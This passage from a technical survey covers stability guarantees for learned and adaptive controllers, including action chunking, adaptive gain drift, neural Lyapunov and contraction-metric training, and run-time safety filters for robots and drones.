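One remedy for exponentially growing error, already common in robotics, is action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if the dynamics are exponentially incrementally stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the error along the run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. The theorem applies to policies that plan each chunk as if stabilising some simulated system, which need not resemble the real one.

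Suppose an imitator controlling the coupled system mistakenly copies the alternating system's expert. If it reacts at every step, it multiplies an error in x₁ by 2.3 each time. If it instead plans 20 actions at a time by simulating the alternating system, its first action is still a wrong correction for x₁. But the simulation then predicts x₁ = 0, so the plan contains no further corrections, and the coupled system's natural stability shrinks the error to 0.38 of its initial size by the end of the chunk. With ten-step chunks, the error would still grow by a factor of 1.85 per chunk. Chunks need at least 15 steps in this example for the error to shrink.

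In their second remedy, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's executed actions during demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the data include the expert's corrections. In the pair of systems above, a small push in x₁ would show whether the expert responds with −1.4x₁ or 0.9x₁. If half of the demonstrations contain noise and half do not, the error along a run is at most proportional to the run's length times the training error. This bound allows the uncontrolled dynamics to be unstable, but it requires the expert's closed loop to be exponentially incrementally stable and the dynamics and policies to be smooth. The noise need not explore every direction, because imitation errors also enter through the actions and so push the state mainly in the same directions as the noise.

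Their experiments match these conditions. In a simulated tool-hanging task, where a low-level controller keeps the arm stable, executing longer chunks of actions raised the success rate. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action did not have the same effect. For a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking was "disastrous", while adding noise during data collection did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

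DAgger, the standard interactive imitation learning method, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action at each state the policy visited, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The training error then measures the policy's error on states it actually reaches. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves, for a plasma model, that a low error on the policy's own runs limits error growth to a polynomial in time, whereas under behaviour cloning the error can grow exponentially. DAgger needs an expert who can answer at unusual states, and it has to run early policies that still make mistakes, which is risky on real hardware.

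Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how often that assumption holds by perturbing one action at many states of twelve simulated manipulation tasks and fitting an exponential rate to the resulting deviation. Over 24 steps without replanning, the deviation clearly shrank at no more than 5.5% of states in any task and clearly grew at 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task. At the other states, the deviation changed by less than a factor of two or the direction of change was uncertain. Replanning at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

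The fitted rate depends heavily on the length of the window. Over eight steps, the share of states with clear growth rose to between 40% and 85%, because the deviation usually grows quickly at first and then levels off. Exponential stability allows initial growth up to the overshoot factor K, so these measurements do not disprove it. But levelling off is not convergence, and Goyal found little sign of the steady contraction that the chunking theorem requires.

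### Policies that jump

All of the bounds so far rely on a Lyapunov function or metric that changes only slightly when a disturbance moves the state slightly. A discontinuous policy can make this fail, and then even a very fast exponential rate provides no robustness. In a 2025 lecture, Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, credits Andrew Teel's work of 2004 with examples of stabilising controllers that arbitrarily small perturbations can destabilise. A system with two states, which could be the closed loop of such a controller, shows how this happens:

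x⁺ = (0, ‖x‖) if x₁ ≠ 0, and x⁺ = (0, 0) if x₁ = 0

From any state with x₁ ≠ 0, the first step sets x₁ to zero without changing the distance to the target, and the second step reaches the target. The target is therefore exponentially stable with K = e^α for every per-step decay rate α.

If a disturbance adds ε to x₁ at every step, x₁ equals ε instead of zero after each step, so the second case never applies. The squared distance from the target then grows by ε² per step. With ε = 0.001, a system that starts at distance 1 is at distance 1.41 after a million steps. Even a disturbance that shrinks toward zero prevents convergence if it never equals exactly zero.

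An arbitrarily small proportional error can also destabilize this system. With a shrinking factor of 0.5 per step and K = 2, the discrete-time version of the earlier condition would allow a proportional error of up to 0.25. But a disturbance that adds ρ‖x‖ to x₁ makes the distance grow by a factor of √(1 + ρ²) per step for any ρ > 0. At ρ = 0.01, the distance doubles in about 14,000 steps.

The system has a Lyapunov function V, equal to 2‖x‖ when x₁ ≠ 0 and ‖x‖ when x₁ = 0. V lies between ‖x‖ and 2‖x‖ and at least halves at every step, which proves exponential stability. However, V jumps by ‖x‖ when x₁ leaves zero, so an arbitrarily small disturbance can cancel a whole step's decrease. If a Lyapunov function shrinks to at most a < 1 times its value at each step and its slope never exceeds a constant s, a disturbance of size d̄ raises it by at most s·d̄, and it ends at or below s·d̄/(1 − a).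 This bound doesn't apply to V because V is discontinuous.

*On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations* (Kellett and Teel, 2002) points out that robustness in discrete time depends on the existence of a smooth Lyapunov function. *On the robustness of KL-stability for difference inclusions* (Kellett and Teel, 2005) proves that the two conditions are equivalent and that a continuous Lyapunov function is enough to imply robustness. The two-state system therefore has no continuous Lyapunov function. A continuous Lyapunov function guarantees that some robustness margin exists, but calculating the margin from K and α also requires a bound on the slope of V.

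Such failures can occur in model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future actions and applies the first one. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) shows that with constraints on the state, or with a required end state and a short planning horizon, the closed loop's asymptotic stability may have "absolutely no robustness". A network that imitates such a controller has the same problem if it copies the controller's jumps faithfully.

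Some discontinuous policies are robust, and some systems need one. Sontag gives the example of a shopping cart that can roll and turn but not slide sideways. No continuous policy that depends only on the state can stabilise it at a chosen position and orientation, because a stabilising policy must switch abruptly between turning left and turning right at some state. *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization* constructs discontinuous policies that bring such systems close to their target despite external disturbances, although measurement errors can make the policies switch rapidly back and forth at a discontinuity. Rawlings proves that model predictive control can tolerate small disturbances even if the policy and the optimal cost are discontinuous. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the cost of any fixed sequence of actions vary continuously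 with the state.

Networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, so they can approximate the two-state system closely but not exactly. For example, a network could replace the jump with a steep ramp, so that the next state is (0, ‖x‖·min(1, |x₁|/w)) for some small width w. This system has a continuous Lyapunov function and tolerates any constant push on x₁ smaller than w. A push of w or more makes the distance from the target grow without limit, as before. With w = 0.001, the system still reaches its target in two steps in every undisturbed test, but a push of 0.001 per step prevents it from converging.

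## Controllers that adapt while they run

An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its parameters during operation in response to the measured error, whereas the policies discussed so far finish learning before they are used. Adaptive control is the oldest form of learned control. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) recounts that proofs of global asymptotic stability appeared around the end of the 1970s. Those proofs assume an exact model structure and no disturbance, and they give no convergence rate.

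### What the update law guarantees

Take the system ẋ = ax + u + d, where the designer does not know a. If a is positive, the state runs away without control. The policy u = −kx with a fixed k above a gives exponential stability with rate k − a, but choosing k requires an upper bound on a. An adaptive controller uses u = −k̂x and raises the gain k̂ whenever there is an error:

dk̂/dt = γx²

The constant γ > 0 sets how fast the controller adapts. In *Robustness in the graph topology of a common adaptive controller*, French, Ilchmann and Ryan (2005) call this rule "ubiquitous in the adaptive control literature".

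Suppose first that d = 0, and let k* be any constant larger than a. The Lyapunov function includes the gain as well as the state:

V = x²/2 + (k̂ − k*)²/(2γ), V̇ = −(k* − a)x²

The terms containing k̂ cancel, so the proof doesn't require knowing a. V never increases, so x and k̂ stay bounded. Since V can't fall below zero, the integral of x² over all time is finite, and because x changes at a bounded rate, it must tend to zero.

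The gain error appears in V but not in V̇, so nothing forces k̂ towards k* or any other particular value. Dividing the two equations of motion shows that x² + (k̂ − a)²/γ stays constant, so each path follows an ellipse and ends at the gain

a + √((k̂(0) − a)² + γx(0)²)

The final decay rate is the square root in this expression, so it depends on the starting state. With γ = 1 and k̂(0) = a, an initial error of 1 takes 1.3 time units to halve, and an initial error of 0.01 takes 132.

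A low initial gain lets small errors grow. If k̂ starts one unit below a, an initial error of 0.001 grows to a peak of about 1 after 7.6 time units, and an initial error of 0.000001 reaches the same peak after 14.5. In *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) use the longer delay for smaller errors to prove that convergence is not uniform over starting states. They also criticise calling such systems globally asymptotically stable when only the plant's state, and not the controller's parameters, converges.

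### A gain that never comes down

With a constant disturbance d ≠ 0, the gain cannot settle. If it did, x would approach a nonzero constant or grow, and k̂ would have to keep rising. Once the gain is large, x is close to d/(k̂ − a), so dk̂/dt is close to γd²/(k̂ − a)². Integrating gives

k̂ ≈ a + (3γd²t)^(1/3), x ≈ (d/(3γt))^(1/3)

The error tends to zero even under a persistent disturbance, which no fixed gain achieves here, but the gain grows without limit. With a = 0, γ = 10 and d = 0.5, the gain is about 20 and the error is 0.026 after 1,000 seconds. After 10,000 seconds, the gain is about 42 and the error is 0.012.

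Real actuators respond with a delay. If the delay is τ seconds, ẋ = −k̂x(t − τ) is stable only for gains below π/(2τ). A delay of 0.05 seconds gives a limit of 31.4, which the drifting gain passes after about 69 minutes. The error is then 0.016, its smallest value since the initial transient, so an engineer watching only the error would see steady improvement until the oscillations began. The oscillations increase x², which makes the gain grow faster.

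French and colleagues prove a version of this failure with a = 0 and a factor in the input that approximates a short delay. For any bound on the disturbance, however small, some disturbance within that bound makes both the state and the gain grow without limit when the system starts at rest. The disturbance can even be constant and stop after a finite time, because by then the gain is too high for the loop to recover. A large enough initial error has the same effect without any disturbance. If the initial error and the total energy of the disturbance are small, however, the state converges to zero and the gain to a finite limit.

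Rohrs and colleagues found the same mechanism in a wide class of adaptive algorithms. A constant disturbance, or a sinusoidal one of any frequency, could raise the loop gain until dynamics missing from the model became unstable. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* lists this parameter drift as one of five mechanisms of instability.

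### Remedies for drift

The most popular remedy, leakage, adds a term that pulls the gain back toward zero: dk̂/dt = γx² − σk̂. Karafyllis and Krstic show that the state and gain then converge exponentially to a ball, even under persistent disturbances. But the ball's radius depends on the unknown parameter, and the target may become unstable because the gain decays when the error is small. For their example with a = 3, their formula for the resting points gives an error of about 0.31 even with no disturbance.

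A deadzone stops adaptation when the error is within a chosen tolerance. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) combines a deadzone with extra nonlinear feedback to bring the state into a ball whose radius the designer chooses, whatever the size of the bounded disturbance. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2025) extends the method to systems where the designer knows only the sign of the input's effect. The disturbance must act through the same channels as the control.

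The actuator still limits how small the tolerance can be. In the scalar example with a = 0, holding the error to 0.05 against d = 0.5 takes a gain of 10, well below the delay limit of 31.4. Against d = 2 it takes a gain of 40, which exceeds that limit, so the loop becomes unstable before the error reaches the deadzone.

### Persistent excitation

Parameter estimates converge to the true values only if the data rule out other values. Suppose a drone estimates a steady wind force θ₁ and a drag coefficient θ₂ from measurements of the total force θ₁ + θ₂v, where v is its velocity. At constant velocity, many combinations of θ₁ and θ₂ fit the measurements equally well. Flying back and forth varies v, which lets the drone determine both parameters.

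To state this in general, let w(t) be the vector of known signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here (1, v). It is persistently exciting if there are constants T > 0 and μ > 0 such that, for every t,

∫ w(τ)w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ μI, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. Every window of length T must therefore contain information about every combination of parameters. If w is also bounded and the estimate θ̂ follows dθ̂/dt = −w(wᵀθ̂ − wᵀθ), the parameter error converges to zero exponentially.

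Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, give an explicit rate. If w̄ is the largest size of w, the squared parameter error shrinks over each window by at least the fraction

2μ²/(w̄²T(1 + w̄²T)²)

For a drone that flies at 1 m/s and reverses every second, T = 2, μ = 2 and w̄² = 2, so the guaranteed reduction is 8% every two seconds, while the true reduction is 98%.

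This argument treats w as an external signal. In an adaptive control loop, w usually contains the system's own state, which depends on the parameter error. Engineers can choose an exciting reference, but this doesn't give them direct control over whether the state is exciting. Jenkins and colleagues show that the excitation depends on the starting state, so the closed loop is uniformly asymptotically stable from all starting states but not globally exponentially stable.

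Their scalar example shows why. The controller adapts a feedback gain to bring the state to 3. If the gain starts far too strong, by p units, it holds the state near 3/(1 + p), where the measurements contain little information about the gain, so the gain corrects itself slowly. With their simulation constants, p takes about 5 time units to fall from 10 to 5, but about 430 to fall from 100 to 50. Global exponential stability, with one K and one α, would require a common limit on these halving times. Near the target the decay rate is 0.5, so a local exponential guarantee still holds.

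The exciting reference also prevents drift in this example. A constant disturbance of 0.5 shifts the resting gain by 0.17 and no further, because any further change would move the state away from 3. The gain could drift in the earlier example because the target was zero, where the gain has no effect.

Jenkins and colleagues reject the argument, made in many earlier papers, that exponential convergence along each path implies global exponential stability and therefore keeps the error within a ball proportional to any disturbance. For a bounded set of starting states, the error converges at some exponential rate and the system tolerates small disturbances, but both the rate and the tolerance shrink as the set grows. They also tested a variant in which the reference model responds to the tracking error. It moved more smoothly, but from their largest starting error it took 12.74 time units to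 settle, compared with 8.19 for the standard design.

Concurrent learning reduces the need for constant excitation by reusing recorded measurements in the update law, so the controller can keep learning from one informative manoeuvre long after it ends. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) combines this method with neural networks that model the system's rate of change.

### Learning the disturbance instead of the parameters

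A controller can also estimate the total effect of wind and modelling errors without identifying any parameters. RISE, short for "robust integral of the sign of the error", does this for systems ẋ = d(x, t) + u. With tracking error e = x − xᵣ and disturbance estimate d̂, it uses

u = ẋᵣ − c·e − d̂, dd̂/dt = k·r + e + s·sgn(e)

where r = d − d̂ is the estimation error and c, k and s are fixed gains. Nobody can measure r directly, but it equals ė + c·e, so its integral needs only measurements of e. The sign function jumps between −1 and 1, but d̂ integrates it, so the control stays continuous. However small the tracking error, the sign term moves the estimate at speed s, which lets it keep up with a changing disturbance.

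For two decades, the general proofs for RISE controllers gave asymptotic convergence without a rate. *Exponential Stability With RISE Controllers* (Patil, Isaly and colleagues, 2021) proves exponential convergence, using a Lyapunov function that decreases at a rate proportional to its value. The disturbance must be smooth, with bounds on its first and second derivatives, and s must exceed a threshold set by those bounds. The gain k may need to grow with the initial error, unless the bounds grow at most linearly with the error. For a wind of 0.5·sin t, the gains c = 3.1, k = 1.1 and s = 1.1 suffice for a convergence rate of 1. The error converges to zero, whereas the fixed feedback −3.1e alone guarantees only that it ends up within 0.16 of zero.

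The paper's stated bound, with K = 1 for the combined error (e, r), is too strong. The proof sets an auxiliary term of the Lyapunov function to zero at the start, but by the paper's formula that term is zero only when e(0) = 0. With the example's gains in still air, an error that starts at e = 0.01 and r = 0 grows to r of about 0.12, twelve times its initial size. The growth factor is larger for smaller initial errors, roughly as 1/√e(0), so no single K works. Correcting the initial value preserves the decay rate α, so RISE converges exponentially fast but is not exponentially stable in the strict sense. Patil and colleagues leave sensor noise and delays to future work.

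### Neural networks that adapt in flight

A neural network can replace the single gain or disturbance estimate. Neural-Fly, a 2022 drone controller, learned features of the wind in advance and adapted only their linear weights in flight. Recent proofs for networks that learn online typically reach an inequality of the form

V̇ ≤ −2αV + C

where C is a constant left over from imperfect learning. If V ≥ k₁‖x‖², the error converges exponentially to a ball of radius √(C/(2αk₁)). *A Dimension-Decomposed Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification in Quadrotor SE(3) Control* (2025) derives a bound of this kind for a quadrotor's attitude error.

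Adding neurons can make the network's approximation error arbitrarily small, but the theorem behind this claim does not give the number needed for a particular wind. In *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025), the proof that the attitude error converges to a small ball applies only once the error enters the region that the network covers. Before that, the error converges to a larger set.

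*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) reports moderate gains in flight tests of a real quadrotor carrying an extra 350 grams, which raised its mass by 35%. Adapting 100 parameters, about 1% of the network's weights, cut the root-mean-square position error by 21% on a figure-of-eight path and by 26% on a circle.

In wind tests, *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) compared a controller that updates a learned correction to its model with a conventional PID controller. The adaptive controller's tracking error was 28.2% lower at 3.75 m/s and 24.3% lower at 5 m/s. Part of that difference may come from predictive control rather than adaptation. When the drone hovered in a 5 m/s wind, its error did not grow, but a steady offset remained despite repeated retraining.

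Online learning can also tune an ordinary controller's gains. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) describes flights of a 39-gram quadrotor past household fans, with a cardboard panel attached to catch the wind. Tuning improved tracking whether the fans were on or off. It also reduced the error under a heavy payload, even though the algorithm's model still used the original mass. The vertical position gain changed most under the payload and hardly at all in the wind. The gains need an upper limit, because the actuator delay that destabilises the scalar example is present here too.

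## Training a controller toward a chosen decay rate

The adaptive controllers in the previous section converge at a rate that depends on their starting state, so an engineer who needs a particular decay rate α has to design for it. Some researchers put α into the training loss and penalise sampled states where a certificate decreases too slowly. Others give the controller a structure that is stable for any parameter values, or correct its actions at run time whenever they would break a decrease condition.

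### Penalising violations at sampled states

Neural Lyapunov control, first presented in 2019, trains a policy and a Lyapunov function V together. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, start from the equations of motion, a region of states and an initial policy. The initial policy is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the best linear feedback for the linearised system under quadratic costs. At each sampled state they compute

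max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇)

The training loss is the average of this quantity over the samples, plus V(0)², and gradient descent on both V and the policy reduces it. A constraint solver then searches the region for states where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. Any states it finds are added to the training set, and training resumes. The solver may return false counterexamples but never misses a real one, so if it finds none, the conditions are proven to hold throughout the region.

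The proved regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than LQR's. Training took about 235 times as long for a two-link balancing robot as for the simpler pendulum. To avoid numerical trouble, the solver skips a small ball around the target, which for the two-link robot has radius 0.1 in a region of radius 0.5. The proof therefore shows that the state gets close to the target, but not that it converges there. Checking the eigenvalues of the linearisation could supply the missing proof of convergence.

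The loss has a trivial solution, because every term is zero if V is zero everywhere. The solver rejects this V, but its counterexamples add nothing to the loss, so they can't move training away from it. Chang and colleagues also use an optional term that favors a V that grows with distance from the target, which removes the problem. *PolarNet* (2026) describes newer methods that use networks whose V is positive away from the target by construction. PolarNet itself is a network whose V has only one critical point. Every Lyapunov function with V̇ < 0 away from the target must have this property, since V̇ is zero wherever the gradient of V is zero.

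### From some decrease to a rate

With zero loss at every state, V̇ ≤ 0, and the solver's check makes the inequality strict. Neither gives a rate. To train for a decay rate α, a designer replaces the loss with

max(0, k₁‖x‖² − V) + max(0, V − k₂‖x‖²) + max(0, V̇ + 2αV)

If this is zero at every state in a region, paths that stay in the region satisfy the exponential bound with rate α and K = √(k₂/k₁). The lower bound on V also rules out the trivial solution V = 0.

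The system ẋ = −x³ + u shows the difference. With V = x² and the policy u = 0, V̇ is −2x⁴, so the first loss is zero everywhere and training leaves the policy unchanged. For α = 0.5, the new third term is x² − 2x⁴, which is positive whenever 0 < |x| < 0.71. Training then strengthens the feedback near the target, and u = −0.5x is enough to remove the violation.

The penalty is weakest near the target, where the rate matters most. If the samples are uniform between −1 and 1, a tenth of them lie within 0.1 of zero but contribute only 0.7% of the loss. Dividing each violation by V would correct this imbalance.

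### Training a contraction metric with its policy

A contraction metric avoids the imbalance because its condition concerns displacements of a fixed length, wherever the state is. Sun and colleagues used this in C3M (2020), a method for following references. Each training sample is a state, a reference state and a reference input. The contraction condition holds if C = AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + 2αM has no positive eigenvalue. To penalise violations, they draw random unit vectors p and average max(0, pᵀCp). The condition involves only one instant, so they can train on 130,000 independent samples without simulating any trajectories. Random vectors can miss a narrow range of directions in which the condition fails, so the loss can be low even when the condition is violated.

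When Sun and colleagues trained with this term alone, the condition held at only about 1% of points. They added two terms that constrain only the metric and penalise violations of Manchester and Slotine's conditions. These conditions require lengths to shrink at rate α in directions that the input can't affect, and to stay unchanged along the input directions. With the added terms, the original condition held at nearly 100% of points. The loss also contains the eigenvalue penalty described earlier, which limits K.

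The extra terms also show which systems the method is unsuitable for. One is a car whose speed and turning rate are both inputs. With zero input the car stays where it is, so a sideways displacement doesn't shrink, and the first extra term is violated for every α > 0. Training with the main term alone produced a poor controller. Training with α = 1 succeeded when the car's speed was a state, kept between 1 and 2, and its acceleration was the input.

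Sun and colleagues usually set the target decay rate α to 0.5, but they raised it to 2 for a robot arm and 3 for a pendulum. In their four main systems, which used 0.5, the fitted decay rate exceeded the target for all but the Segway and reached 1.72 for a landing drone. The Segway's slightly lower fitted rate is still compatible with the target, which allows a larger constant K in the exponential bound than the fit used. The learned controllers computed each action in under half a millisecond, while a model predictive controller took 2 to 3.5 seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning had nearly twice the total error of C3M, their method, on the quadrotor but slightly less on the simple car.

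None of these measurements covers the states between samples. *Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems* (2024) addresses this by building its penalties from upper and lower bounds on the terms of the contraction condition. A proof for the whole region is a separate step, which Sun and colleagues completed for only one system, at a rate of 0.1.

### Why a higher rate is harder to train

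Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with neural networks. For the hovering drone, any quadratic Lyapunov function can be written, up to scale, as

V = s·e² + (v + r·e)²

where e is the position error, v the velocity, and s and r are positive constants. (If r were not positive, V could not decrease everywhere.) At states where v = −r·e, a change in the commanded acceleration doesn't change V̇, and V̇ = −2rV under every policy. A proved rate of α therefore requires r to be at least α. With r = α and the best choice of s, which is α² + 1, the overshoot factor is

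K = α + √(α² + 1)

and a drone at rest one metre from its mark must accelerate towards it at 2α² + 1 m/s² or more.

| α | Smallest K | K/α | Acceleration one metre away (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 2.12 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.12 | 2.03 | 33 |

If training also caps K at 10, no quadratic V can prove a rate above 4.95, however large the network or strong the motors. With real motors, the limit is lower. If α is set too high, no choice of parameters can remove every violation from the loss, and gradient descent spreads the remaining violations across states.

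Raising α from 1 to 4 requires eleven times the acceleration but shrinks the general error ball K·d̄/α by only 16%. Wind acts only on velocity, so with the same V, the position error ends at or below d̄/(α√(α² + 1)), a bound nearly twelve times smaller at α = 4 than at α = 1. The benefit of a faster rate therefore depends on where the disturbance enters and which error matters.

### Training against the disturbance itself

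Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, add the effect of the disturbance to the loss. The designer chooses an output z, such as position alone, and training searches for the smallest gain G that bounds its final error by G·d̄. Let V be the squared length of a small displacement in the metric, and let δz and δw be the accompanying differences in output and disturbance. Their two conditions amount to

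V̇ ≤ −2αV + m‖δw‖² and ‖δz‖² ≤ G · (2αV + (G − m)‖δw‖²)

for some constant m > 0. By the first, 2αV ends at or below m·‖δw‖² if the disturbance difference keeps a fixed size. Substituting this into the second gives ‖δz‖ ≤ G‖δw‖. The loss penalises violations of both conditions, keeps C3M's two terms for the metric, and adds G itself.

In simulated flights that started on the reference, with disturbances of size up to 1, the quadrotor's position error was 37% lower than with C3M. For the other three systems the reduction was 11% to 14%, well within the spread between runs. The clearest gain was in planning for a planar drone among obstacles, where the guaranteed error was small enough for a planner to find a route, while C3M's was too large. That comparison is biased toward the new method, because its bound covers only position and C3M's covers the whole state.

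Sharma and colleagues found that the decay rate was the most influential training setting. Convergence was slow when the rate was too low, and training produced no stabilising controller when it was too high. The rates that worked correspond to α between about 0.25 and 1 in the main condition. Violations still occurred after training, about as often as with C3M. Sharma and colleagues describe this style of training as potentially brittle and wasteful of data.

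A controller can be trained for robustness without a decay rate in its loss. *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that disturbs the system, for example by changing a pendulum's mass or friction, while the policy and the Lyapunov function V learn to withstand it. The adversary's strength is limited because a strong enough disturbance may leave no stable equilibrium. The controller reached the target in all four simulated tasks, under both random and adversarial disturbances. The original neural Lyapunov control, using known dynamics, failed in three of those eight tests. The robust method also converged fastest, but its loss contains only max(0, V̇), with no decay rate, so that speed is not guaranteed.

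### Building stability into the controller

A penalty can always leave some violations. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) instead describes a family of controllers that all make the target locally exponentially stable, so training can use any cost function and any optimiser. The method applies to systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u and requires f, B and a linear feedback Lx that stabilises the linearised system.

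The controller keeps an internal copy x̂ of the state, which follows

dx̂/dt = f(x) + B(x)u − s(x − x̂)

Subtracting this from the true dynamics shows that the gap ζ = x − x̂ obeys ζ̇ = s(ζ), whatever action the controller takes. The designer chooses s so that the gap fades exponentially. A second internal state q responds to the gap and fades by itself once the gap is gone. The action is

u = Lx̂ + h(q, x̂, x)

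where h is a learned function that is zero when q = 0 and x̂ = x. Near the target, the gap fades first, then q, and what remains is the linear feedback. The network shapes the motion before that, since q can start from a value computed from the initial state.

Furieri also proves the converse, that every smooth controller with access to the full state that achieves local exponential stability can be written in this form. In the proof, q simulates the system under the given controller, and h replaces the linear feedback with that controller's action. Restricting training to this family therefore excludes no such controller, although a finite network can represent only part of the family.

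Furieri trains a recurrent network in which the eigenvalues governing the gap and q have real parts of −ε − log(1 + e^μ), where μ is a trainable parameter and ε > 0 is fixed. These real parts are below −ε for every μ, so no gradient step can make the eigenvalues unstable. The designer can also choose the local decay rate. In the coordinates x, ζ and q, the linearised closed loop is block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the linear feedback loop, the gap and q. If the feedback loop's eigenvalues all have real parts below −α and ε is at least α, the closed loop decays locally at rate α. This does not control the overshoot factor K.

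Exponential stability also makes the training cost more reliable. Simulations stop at some time T, but the cost that matters accumulates over an infinite horizon. With a quadratic cost, the omitted part shrinks like e^(−2αT) once the system is near the target. The cubic system's accumulated squared error is infinite, so a finite simulation always omits an infinite cost.

Furieri tested the design on a simulated cart that had to travel two metres while its pendulum avoided two obstacles, and compared it with an ordinary network and a standard recurrent network. All three policies had about 7,300 parameters and started from the same linear feedback. The structured policy reached a lower loss in fewer episodes than the other two. The ordinary network became unstable in one of five training runs, and its loss spiked in two others. The recurrent network eventually reached a similar loss, but without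 a stability guarantee.

### What "local" costs

Furieri's theorem does not specify the size of the region of attraction. Suppose training produces the closed loop ẋ = −x + 100x³, which belongs to the family and has a local decay rate of 1. It converges from an initial error of 0.09 but diverges from 0.11. A controller that converges from every initial error belongs to the same family, but the structure does not make training favor it. The region of attraction can even shrink during training without violating the guarantee.

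The cart succeeded in simulation starting two metres from its goal, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Furieri suggests combining the structure with a Lyapunov function or contraction metric to estimate and enlarge the region. Doing so would again require checking the states.

Simpler structures restrict the policy's slopes, meaning how the action changes with each input. *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives inequalities on these slopes and simplifies them to conditions on their signs. In a network with tanh units, each slope is a sum of products of weights and positive factors, so fixing the signs of the weights fixes the signs of the slopes. The reinforcement learning algorithm needs no change, but a separate network controls each dimension.

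Constraining only the signs of a controller's slopes can guarantee local exponential stability, but not a chosen decay rate. For example, a drone whose commanded acceleration decreases as position error and velocity increase behaves like a damped spring near its target, so it is locally exponentially stable. But with a stiffness of 1 and a damping of 0.01, its decay rate is 0.005 per second, and an oscillation takes over two minutes to halve. Guaranteeing a chosen rate would also require minimum slopes. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) uses a related design for power grids. Each controller's response must increase with the local voltage deviation, be zero when the deviation is zero, and stay below a maximum slope. These constraints give local exponential stability by construction while letting the network learn the shape of the response.

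### Correcting the action at run time

If a Lyapunov function V is already known, a controller can check each action before using it. Dawson and colleagues describe the standard filter, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies V̇ ≤ −cV. When the input enters the dynamics linearly, this problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

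Suppose the hovering drone with V = 2e² + 2ev + v² is at rest one metre from its mark and the policy proposes zero acceleration. The filter changes the command to −2 m/s² for α = 1 but only to −0.2 m/s² for α = 0.1, so a smaller α leaves the policy more freedom. For α above 1, the filter has no solution at states where v = −e, because no action there meets the condition.

A policy trained without its filter may rely on actions that the filter later changes. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) makes the filter a differentiable part of the network so that training accounts for its corrections, but this requires a known Lyapunov function. *FESSNC* (2024) first trains a controller with a loss for exponential stability. It then applies a closed-form correction, because training on a finite sample of states can't guarantee the stability condition at all of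 the infinitely many possible states.

Filtering is most useful when a policy has to learn on real hardware. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* describes a hydraulic cylinder that pushes against a stiff spring and must follow a changing force. The researchers first trained a network on recorded data to predict the machine's eight measured states. They then trained a contraction metric on simulated runs labelled stable or unstable, using a loss that pushed the contraction expression below zero for stable runs and above zero for unstable ones. The reinforcement learning policy adjusts the two gains of a conventional force controller.

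The filter computes the smallest correction Δu that satisfies the inequality aΔu ≤ b, where a and b come from the learned model, the learned metric and the current force error. The correction is zero if b is not negative and b/a otherwise. The conventional controller runs 1,000 times a second and receives new gains 100 times a second.

Two design choices limit what the filter can guarantee. The researchers set a low rate, α = 0.1, so that the filter would act only when there was a risk of instability. At that rate, with time in seconds, the exponential factor takes about seven seconds to halve, while the target forces complete a cycle every half second to two seconds. The filter also tests contraction only along the force error, one of eight state directions, although the theorem requires contraction along all of them. Testing one direction isn't enough even for the drone. Under the undamped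 policy u = −2e, a displacement in position alone passes the test with α = 1, yet the drone oscillates forever.

In tests on the machine, the researchers randomised the controller's gains, including negative values. The system became unstable without the filter and stayed stable with it. The share of time steps that violated the condition fell from 74.75% to 37.50%. (The study says the certificate "was verified" at these steps, but a controller known to be stable scored 0.14%, so they must be violations.) The average correction was 0.3% of the maximum output, and the filter left the stable controller's actions unchanged.

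Some violations remained, so the filter did not always meet its inequality and contraction was not enforced throughout, even in the one direction tested. The filter also failed to prevent instability when proportional gains exceeded 100. The researchers suspect that the cause was sensor noise, which was scarce in the metric's training data, or that the filter was too slow for such a fast system. They therefore limited the gains during learning.

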